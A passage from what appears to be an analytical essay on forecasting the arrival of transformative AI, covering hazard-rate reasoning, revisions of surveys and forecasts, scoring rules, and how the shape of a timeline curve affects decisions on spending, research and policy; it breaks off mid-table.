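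None of these forecasters has made a mistake, even though their median dates move later. With the rising hazard, the wait gets shorter, but the median date still moves from year 12 to year 13 and then to the middle of year 16. With the falling hazard, the date moves by more than a year for each year that passes, because the forecaster increasingly suspects that the problem is hard.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* discusses "Platt's law", the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Someone with a constant hazard of 2.3% a year would follow this law and still be consistent, though people usually cite it to mock forecasters. Forecasts for milestones that AI has already reached are better evidence of careless answers. ESPAI's 2022 round asked when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The median answer was 2027, even though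 an AI called Pluribus had beaten a past champion in 2019.

### What moved ESPAI's date

ESPAI's combined 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Opinion seems to have changed little between 2016 and 2022, then shifted sharply over the next year.

But six years without HLMI should have made the date later. If the combined hazard in 2016 was constant, time alone would have moved the date to 2067, so something else brought it about seven years closer. If the hazard was rising like the Weibull curve in the table, time alone would have added only about five months, and other influences brought the date a year or two closer. So researchers probably became somewhat more optimistic about the pace of AI between 2016 and 2022, although this is hard to see from the published dates.

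The 2022 forecast has two published points, a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A year without the event would have moved the 50% date to about 2061. The 2023 forecast put it at 2047, so other influences moved it about 14 years earlier, not just the 13 years between the two forecasts. The average hazard rate between the 10% and 50% points rose from 1.9% to 2.9% a year. We calculated these rates from combined forecasts, and the change looks smaller in them than in the dates. Raising a constant hazard by half shortens a 38-year wait by about 13 years but a 5-year wait by less than two. This may help explain why Grace and colleagues found that the 50% dates for the 32 narrow tasks in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

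Answers may change between ESPAI rounds for reasons other than new evidence about AI, because each round draws a new sample. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 round had answered in 2016, and in 2023 the organizers recruited from six publication venues instead of two (though this seems to have had little effect on the answers). In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tried to survey the same people again. They wrote to all 352 of the 2016 respondents and matched 49 to their earlier answers. That group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, but according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the change was not statistically significant. A constant hazard would account for about three of the 14 years. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but as far as the researchers knew, this was the first survey to return to the same people about AI timelines.

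### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts much more often, and it publishes its reasons.

| Revision | Forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: late 2029 | A new model, which expects AI to speed up research less before it fully automates coding |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
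| August 2026 | The same median: November 2027 | New methods based on coding uplift and company revenue |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters: Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | An outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

Only three or four months passed between posts, so the passage of time explains little of this. The rest comes from a mixture of new evidence and new methods. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the April post, reports that the group switched to a new version of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The post doesn't show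 how many months each change contributed. The group could show this by rerunning its model with one change at a time and publishing the date after each step.

A forecaster who takes full account of each piece of evidence can't predict which way she will next revise her forecast, because if she could, she would revise it now. After December 2025 the group moved its forecast earlier three times in a row, which could mean that it was reacting too slowly. But three revisions in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

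Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the people who shortened their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. He agrees with the direction of the group's revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries that some people are now overreacting.

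Organizers can also test whether a forecaster overreacts to evidence. They take her probability for a fixed deadline, square each change she makes to it, and add up the squares until the question is settled. If she reacts by the right amount, the expected total is p(1 − p), where p is her first probability, or 0.21 if she starts at 30%. Someone who goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again has already reached 0.27 before the final move to 0% or 100%. The total for any single question can exceed the expected total by chance, so organizers should average over many questions.

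### A speed-up that the model gave under 4%

The November revision followed a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their model's most aggressive distribution, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given a less than 4% chance of a factor that large by November.

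The forecasts changed a lot in response. Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029, which implies an average hazard rate of 29% a year from August. If "likely in 2027" means more than 50% by the end of that year (assuming no deliberate slowdown), the rate is now at least 61% a year.

A surprise like this does not prove that the August distribution was too narrow. Things with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, and a group that forecasts twenty unrelated quantities is more likely than not to see at least one. But the speed-up from AI is central to this model, and the forecast was less than three months old. Suppose a reader in August gave an 80% chance that the model's range was about right and a 20% chance that it should have been much wider. If a factor of 1.7 had a 4% chance under the model's range and a 20% chance under the wider one, the surprise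 should raise her confidence in the wider range from 20% to 56%.

The new estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, with the same 80% share, AI would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

Lifland and colleagues' confidence in August came partly from agreement between three methods. Their estimates of the Automated Coder's arrival from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue nearly coincided, and they wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" as a result. But all three methods fed into the same model, with inputs guessed by the same people. An error in how the model treats AI's contribution to research would have affected every date, and agreement between methods that share an error is little reason to narrow a curve.

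Two of the forecasters had widened their curves to allow for unknown mistakes, but mainly toward later dates, and the surprise pointed to earlier ones. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Nearly 41 of the 43 years between Lifland's 10% and 90% dates came after his median. An unknown mistake can make a model's predicted progress too slow as easily as too fast, so a forecaster who widens her curve should usually add some probability to the next year or two as well as to the distant tail.

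The same advice applies to the November curve. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their model had been wrong, so it may still contain the error. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but these also share evidence with one another.

### Scoring a forecast that hasn't finished

Organizers can score a curve before the event happens, because a year without arrival is also an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. If the event arrives in year k, she scores ln[F(k) − F(k−1)]. If it has not arrived by the end of year T, she scores ln S(T). In terms of yearly hazards, her score is

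the sum of ln(1 − hazard) over the years without arrival, plus ln(hazard) for the year of arrival

so the organizers can update it every January. The table shows the scores of Ann, whose hazard is always 5.6%, and Ben, whose hazard is 1% for eight years and about 14% after that.

| What happens | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of year 5 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| Arrival in year 3 | −3.00 | −4.63 |
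| Arrival in year 12 | −3.52 | −2.49 |

After five years without the event, Ben is ahead, but only because he gave that outcome about 1.3 times the probability that Ann did. If the event had happened in year three, Ann would have been ahead by a factor of five. Until the event happens, a forecaster who said it never would always has the best score. An early ranking therefore mostly shows who expects the event latest, and publishing it as a measure of skill would be misleading.

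The log score also requires some rules in advance. Everyone has to use the same periods, since a decade gets more probability than a single year. A forecaster who gave 0% to the period in which the event happens would score minus infinity, so the organizers should forbid 0% or announce what they will replace it with.

A dated binary series is simpler to score, because each deadline is a yes-or-no question with its own Brier score. A near miss can score badly on a single deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and 95% by the end of 2029, and the event happens in January 2029. She scores 0.64 on the first deadline, which is poor, and 0.0025 on the second, which is excellent. *Forecasting AI Progress* favors whole curves over single dates partly for this reason. Summing Brier scores over many evenly spaced deadlines gives partial credit for being close,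 whereas the log score gives none. A forecaster who put 1% on the year of arrival gets the same log score whether the rest of her probability was on the year before or on the 2060s.

No scoring rule can show from one event whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because that takes many separate forecasts. Asking about ten deadlines doesn't help much, because the same arrival settles all of them. Waiting a long time doesn't help much either. The chance of ten years without arrival is 60% at a constant annual hazard of 5% and 35% at 10%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two hazards would be only 63% confident in the lower one after ten years without arrival.

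In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted risks to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard about questions that nobody can settle for decades, but the score measures agreement with the other forecasters, who may all be wrong.

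### Scores on nearer milestones

The usual substitute is to score the same people on questions that have already been settled. Levermore (2023) did this for the 32 narrow tasks in ESPAI's 2016 round, using the median answers of the people who gave dates. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks by February 2023, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as distant, and to 0.29 if they had been closer by the same factor. Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

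The experts forecast the total well, but there is less evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who expected 9 successes and gave every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method makes the experts look worse than they were, because he rounded their probabilities down to the nearest answer they had given. If an expert gave a task a 10% chance by three years and 50% by ten, he counted the forecast for five and a half years as 10%. When he randomly shuffled the forecasts among tasks, the score was 0.31, so the experts probably had some idea of the order.

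The 2022 round did much worse on the same tasks. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, achieved five of them, for which the median forecasts had been between four and ten years. Because one system achieved so many, the eight misses were not all independent. Alexander suspects that respondents in both rounds picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. Such answers happened to be right in 2016 and wrong in 2022, so a score from the first round alone would have made the method look reliable.

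Shorter-term forecasts have also had mixed results. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
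| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but actual revenue was nearly double the forecast. One participant, who published their own results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was slightly too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The participants were hardly typical, since half expected HLMI by 2030.

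Groups with later timelines forecast AI progress less accurately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most LEAP panelists expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd, a panelist who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

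The largest miss was in mathematics. In the latest ESPAI round, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Assuming a constant hazard, that median implied about a 4% chance of a solution by then. In 2023, ESPAI respondents had put the same milestone 27 years away, so the estimate had not moved any closer after a year of progress.

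The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found a similar pattern in the XPT. Experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Across all the settled questions, including those on subjects such as energy and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend.

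### How far these scores carry over

There is only weak evidence for adopting the long-range curves of the forecasters with the best recent scores. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the XPT, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Someone who expects AGI late may expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as anyone else does, but think the scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a whole job. Todd's review gives some support to that view, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment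 by now.

A milestone should change the long-range curve more when its probability differed more between the rival views. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast view, under which transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, and a slow view, under which it has a 10% chance. Her overall figure is 30%. AI then passes a difficult test, which had a 70% chance of happening under the fast view. If the chance was 20% under the slow view, her figure for 2032 should rise to 41%. If it was 60%, her figure should rise only to about 32%, even if the result astonished the public.

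The AI Futures Project uses a more direct method, measuring how fast the world is moving through its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later raised it to 75%. At 65%, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that every remaining step takes longer by the same factor, but they expected some steps to slow down further as growth in computing power and staff slowed. Then METR's November estimate implied that AI's contribution to its own progress, the milestone that mattered most for the arrival date, was five months ahead of the scenario, although the average over many milestones had been behind.

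The forecasting errors of the past two years are a good reason to give the next few years more probability than surveys like ESPAI did, especially for purely intellectual work. They are weaker evidence about the 2040s, because a group can underestimate progress in mathematics for two years and still be right that robotics or institutional change will take decades.

Organizers can ask each respondent beforehand how much a milestone would change her forecast. Along with her curve, she picks two or three milestones due in the next year and, for each one, gives her chance of transformative AI by 2032 if it happens and if it doesn't. The average of the two answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, should equal her present figure, which gives organizers another consistency check. If her forecast has moved much further by the end of the year than she said it would, they can ask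 her what else changed.

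## What the shape of the curve means for planning

Most practical decisions require more than a median date. Anyone choosing between a one-year project and an eight-year one needs to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive in between. Ann and Ben, the two hypothetical forecasters, have the same 12-year median but would disagree about which research programs can finish before AI arrives. Ben would be more hopeful than Ann about an eight-year program and less hopeful about a twenty-year one.

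### Weighting a project by survival and leverage

If a project delivers all its value at time t, and is worthless if AI has arrived by then, its expected value is its full value multiplied by S(t). Toby Ord applies this calculation to a book. He allows five years for planning it, selling it to a publisher, writing it and waiting for it to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book's expected value is about 80% of what it would be if AI were certain to come later.

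This treats the work as equally important whenever AI arrives, which is seldom true. A fuller version is

expected value = the sum over arrival years of P(arrival in that year) × work completed by then × leverage in that year

where leverage is how much a unit of completed work improves the outcome if AI arrives in that year. It may be high for early arrival, when few other people have worked on the problem.

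A post on the blog Multiplier compares starting a policy job in January 2027 with first taking a two-year master's degree, which would make someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the median date, the end of 2033, she would work for seven years before then without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it, so the two options tie. Using a spread of arrival dates instead of the median puts the degree slightly ahead.

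Some of the most important decisions about AI will come after it arrives, so the post then uses estimates of their timing from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Leaving out the years after 2036, when the degree makes no difference, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. But if work matters three times as much when the crucial period comes before 2029, the job scores (3 × 15) + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree still scores 63.

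The degree is the worse choice once the multiplier for the early years exceeds 1.2. The post's figure of 3 comes from a 2024 survey question about something slightly different, and its author says it could be quite wrong. A planner in this position would learn more by spending an hour on the leverage estimate than by moving her median by a year.

Work that isn't finished in time can still have value. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished research agenda could still guide what capable AI researchers work on. If an unfinished project keeps 30% of its value, a project with a 50% chance of finishing in time is worth 65% of its full value, rather than the 50% it would be worth if late work had no value.

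### Two forecasts from early 2026

Early in 2026, Ord split one of Kokotajlo's published forecasts by US presidential term. The forecast was about when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Chance of arrival | Chance if it has not happened before | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
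| Rest of the current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 11% a year |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 17% a year |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 11% a year |
| Later | 24% | | |

The hazard peaks in the second period. The drop from 35% to 13% in the chance-of-arrival column makes the decline look much steeper than it is, because only 37% of the probability is left by 2033. A government that reaches 2033 without such an AI would still face about a one-in-three chance of its arrival during that term.

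The hazard rate after 2037 is less clear. AI Futures Project quotes Kokotajlo as leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, which would imply an average rate of about 10% a year from 2037. Ord puts the forecast's 90% date after 2050, which would imply an average of at most 6% a year.

Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. This implies average hazard rates of 3.5% a year for the first three years, 6.5% from then until 2038, and 1.8% for the 88 years after that. This curve also has a peak, though a lower and wider one.

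The two forecasts are useful here as illustrations. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, while Ord's median was still 2038 in a later interview with Robert Wiblin. Both curves show a higher hazard in the years just after 2028 than in the years before, so people planning with either curve could agree on when to be ready, but they would disagree about how much to hold back for the 2040s.

### What each shape favors

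Ord's median was 12 years away when he gave it, so the table compares his curve with three earlier examples that have the same median. It gives the chance that a five-year project finishes before AI arrives, if AI has not arrived when the project starts.

| Hazard | Starts now | Starts in 5 years | Starts in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 5.6% a year | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Rising, Weibull with κ = 2 | 89% | 70% | 55% |
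| Peaked, Ord's forecast | 79% | 72% | 83% |
| Falling, even odds of 12% or 2% a year | 72% | 77% | 81% |

Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the chance that a temporary rule lasting those five years would be in force when AI arrives.

For money, the simplest test compares spending this year with spending next year. If each dollar does equal good, waiting is better when

(1 + growth of the fund) × (1 − hazard) > 1

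For a fund that grows by 5% a year, the two options are equal at a hazard of 4.8%.

Under the constant hazard, waiting a year is slightly worse than spending now (1.05 × 0.944 = 0.99), and it will be worse by the same amount next year. Since large grants usually do less good per dollar than small ones, the funder should spend a steady share of the remaining money each year and keep a steady share in reserve for emergencies. No five-year period suits a temporary rule better than another, so a rule worth having now is worth renewing until AI arrives.

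Preparation is more valuable when the hazard is rising. Under the rising curve in the table, the fund should grow for about five years, until the hazard passes 4.8%, and then pay out. Long research projects should start immediately, because an eight-year project has a 73% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and only a 50% chance if it starts in five years. A rule that expires after five years would lapse just as the hazard grew, so it should either last longer or tighten on a schedule.

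Temporary rules make most sense under a peaked hazard. On Ord's curve, a five-year rule has a 21% chance of covering AI's arrival if it begins now, 28% if it begins in 2031 and 17% if it begins in 2036. Legislators might accept strict limits on AI training for the five years from 2031 that they would never accept permanently. Staff training programs should aim to have people in post before the peak, and the emergency reserve should be largest then. If the peak passes without AI, the money left over can go to slower work, such as founding research fields. The danger is misjudging when the peak will come, so the rule should end only after a review of whether the reasons for expecting a decline have come true.

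When the hazard falls over time, as in the falling curve, spending is better than saving for about nine years. If AI still hasn't arrived, the hazard is then low enough to switch to saving. Emergency measures should start now and have review dates, when a quiet period would be a reason to relax them. The reserve can shrink as time passes, and long research projects become safer the longer AI takes to arrive. Before adopting this strategy, a planner should check that the fall isn't just the result of averaging forecasts from people who disagree.

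The value of training depends only weakly on the curve's shape. Suppose a two-year course raises output in each later year of a 30-year career, and work counts equally until AI arrives. The course makes up for the work lost during it if it raises yearly output by 13% under Ord's curve, 14% under the falling one, 15% under the constant one and 19% under the rising one. A course that doubles someone's output is worth taking under all four, unless work in the next two years matters far more than later work.

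The test for money covers only one year, and applying it over longer periods leads to odd conclusions. A fund growing at 5% a year outpaces a 1.8% annual hazard by so much that someone who accepts Ord's curve could do best, on paper, by spending nothing until the next century. In practice, many other people will probably have worked on the problem by then, so a saved dollar should do less good than one spent today.

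### The case for a peak around 2030

A peak in a survey's curve might come from rounding or from how an analyst combined the answers. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) makes the best causal argument for a real peak. It argues that AI is most likely to reach a new level while the computing power and research labor behind it are growing fastest, and that neither can keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030.

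The computing power available for AI is tripling every year. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. After one more doubling, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories, which depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks this could limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 56% a year, and tripling it would take two and a half years instead of one.

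Electricity and money are also limits. AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would need 40%. Training runs a hundred times larger than those planned for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, which companies could pay only if AI earned trillions. The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can multiply its staff by ten every four years for long. By the article's estimate, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven if growth in both computing power and staff slows sharply.

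If every tripling of computing power brings the same chance of success, the hazard drops by about 60% when growth slows from 200% to 56% a year. It stays above zero because computing power is still growing and researchers can still have ideas.

The article's probabilities imply a much weaker peak in the hazard rate than its argument suggests. Assuming no major pause, it gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one in which AI arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario covers arrival through the end of 2029, the hazard rate averages 16% a year until then and 12% a year from 2030 through 2035. Moving ten points from the fast scenario to the medium one would make the hazard rate rise instead, from 11% to 14%. According to the article, these probabilities can easily move by 25 points depending on the day.

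The main objection is that AI may take over the research. A shortage of human researchers would then matter much less, and better algorithms could partly make up for slower growth in chips. Evidence from 2026 favors this view more than evidence from 2025 did. 80,000 Hours reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months before 2024. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Revenue at the leading companies grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold yearly rate in the first nine months of 2026.

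At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. He reasoned that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and that they couldn't keep up that pace once it used most of their training compute. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now uses most of that compute, but these figures don't yet show the slowdown he expected.

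High revenue could also ease the physical limits. TSMC spent about $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years, a small sum for an industry earning trillions. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the present price for it. But new factories and power stations take years to build however much anyone pays, and automated researchers still need computing power for their experiments.

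Revenue may stop growing first. AI might master well-defined tasks but remain poor at long, vague ones. If coding is half of a software engineer's job, making it ten times faster less than doubles her total output. Once AI had taken over the tasks it could do, investors would have less reason to pay for the next expansion, and the lack of money would lower the hazard.

A high hazard between now and the early 2030s has better support than a steep fall afterward. Planners can judge whether the hazard has fallen by watching what drives it. If chip production and research budgets are still growing fast in 2031, the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived is a poor reason to relax. If that growth has stalled and AI is adding little to research, the hazard has probably fallen.

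### Models of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) contains the most detailed model of when to spend. In the model, a single funder divides money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers and savings. Research and influence make the world better prepared. The chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, so extra work helps most in the middle of the range. The funder tries to maximize the chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates.

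The table shows the share of the fund that the model would have the funder spend each year in the 2020s.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

If safety is hard, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is close, because the funder has to reach the steep part of the S-curve quickly, but lower when AGI is far off, because the money does more good after it has grown. All the rates in the table are higher than what funders were then spending, which was at most 3%.

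By the one-year test, the funder should have saved more, because Cook and Corlouer assumed that the money would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing toward 8.5%, which is above most of the hazard rates in this section. The funder in their model still spends early because doubling the research budget in any one year produces only 1.23 times as much progress, so a funder who waits can't make up for lost years by spending everything at once.

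They also tested a "fire alarm", a short period in which everyone knows that AGI is coming. The model's measure of success rose by 36% when 10% of the fund could be spent in the last six months, and by 56% when 20% could be spent over a full year. This is the best quantitative argument for keeping a reserve, though it depends on people being able to recognize the alarm. Including the alarm in the model also made it optimal to spend more beforehand.

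The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It largely leaves out research that other people would do anyway. It also forecasts arrival by fitting a lognormal curve to two points, and a lognormal's hazard always rises and then falls. The results therefore show how spending should depend on the median date if the hazard peaks, but not what a constant or rising hazard would imply.

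*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model with the same kind of curve. Its donors decide once a decade, can turn money into research instantly, and value whatever money is left after a safe AGI arrives. If the median arrival date is around 2050, they invest at first, spend about 3% a year as that date approaches, and cut back if it passes without AGI. If the median is ten years away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. These rates are lower than Cook and Corlouer's partly because the donors have another use for the money and can buy research at the last minute.

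A reply to a reader also applies the model to labor instead of money. If recruiting and training increase the number of workers by 20% a year, and the median is 2050, then under the model everyone recruits until 2050 and only then starts research. Few people would follow that advice, but it shows how much an assumed growth rate can delay direct work.

Newer models cover a shorter period, the months in which AI automates its own development. In these models, "hazard" means the monthly chance of a catastrophe rather than of AI's arrival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), one month of safety research at the usual level reduces the hazard in every later month by 8.3%. A month of research done early therefore lowers the hazard in more months than one done late. The paper bases the 8.3% figure on the AI Futures Project's judgments and treats the true productivity of safety research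 as unknown.

### Whether to plan mainly for early arrival

Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast, and that plans should cover the whole range of possible arrival dates. He wants governments to do more to guard against early arrival. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that need five years or more. He once thought AGI might arrive too soon for him to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, and is glad he did. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI's arrival.

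Long projects also have to work in a world different from today's. By 2035 the leading companies may have changed, China may make its own advanced chips, and the public may want much stricter rules. Ord concludes that people should put less effort into plans tailored to the present US administration or to whichever company is ahead.

In a reply to Ord, Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, which implies an average hazard rate of 12% a year in the first half of that period and 16% in the second. He argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that work is easier to aim when little has changed. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than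 work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

The disagreement is partly about probability. Ord's five-year book has an 80% chance of being in time by his own forecast, and about 50% by Kokotajlo's. The rest of the disagreement is about leverage. Ord concedes that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

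Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, estimated the relative value of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years and work aimed at the 50 years after that, at a time when most people thought AI was far away. He reasoned that if nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it, so an extra hour is worth less when many other hours will follow. Colleagues' median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as direct work on late arrival.

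He then assumed that work attracts more work, so that an early boost keeps growing until AI arrives. In this version, work on the later period was about 50% more valuable. Individual estimates varied enormously, and he noted that switching from one person's numbers to another's could reverse the answer. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Ord's curve gives 57% to arrival within 20 years and 26% to the next 50. If we put that ratio into the second version and keep its other number the same, work on the earlier period becomes more than six times as valuable. But most people today are choosing between the next three years and the ten after them.

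Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. The paper estimates that this future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if full automation arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

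They think that experienced researchers who can start today probably meet that standard, but that funders don't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, they tentatively favor planning for 2045. Of the objections to his own view, Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to a similar one. They admit that their ranking could have been different if they had made the estimates on another day.

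Forethought deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, but the hazard curves can supply that. Arrival from 2028 through 2035 is about five times as likely as arrival by the end of 2027 on Ord's curve, and about three times as likely on Kokotajlo's. Both forecasts are for milestones later than the automation of AI research, so the ratios for Forethought's scenarios are probably lower. Even so, a funder with no special advantage in the next year or two has little reason to stake everything on that period.

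Some work doesn't require this choice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that because AI could arrive within a few years, developers need an "anytime" approach that they could put into practice whenever it arrives. A research program can follow the same principle by producing something usable every year, even if its main result is ten years away.

Being unprepared is often worse than preparing too soon, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Multiplying the harm of being unprepared by its probability gives planners a way to decide when to stop spending.

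### When the plan changes the curve

Most of these calculations treat the arrival date as something planners can't affect. Cook and Corlouer state this assumption and expect it to matter little for early dates. But governments can slow AI down, and a frightening forecast makes them more likely to try.

Suppose a treaty halved Kokotajlo's hazard rate during the next presidential term. The chance of arrival in that term, if transformative AI had not already arrived, would drop from 49% to 28%. The chance of reaching January 2033 without it would rise from 37% to 52%, which would make research due to finish that month 40% more valuable. Slowing AI down and starting long projects therefore support each other. A planner who decides on each separately, using the original curve, will undervalue the research.

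The size of the effect is hard to predict. In the main example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cutting the share of effort that goes to AI research from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 months to 22. The paper also describes conditions in which slowing down increases the total risk of catastrophe, because people spend longer running dangerous systems while safety does not improve.

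### Repeating the decision with another curve

Because question format can change the shape of an elicited curve, a planner should repeat each decision with the curve from each format. With the two curves from ESPAI's 2023 medians for HLMI, one with a rising hazard and the other with a peak, three invented decisions come out like this:

| Decision | Curve from dates | Curve from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
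| Start a 5-year project worth 1.3 times an immediate alternative | Yes: 0.90 × 1.3 = 1.17 | Yes: 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.23 |
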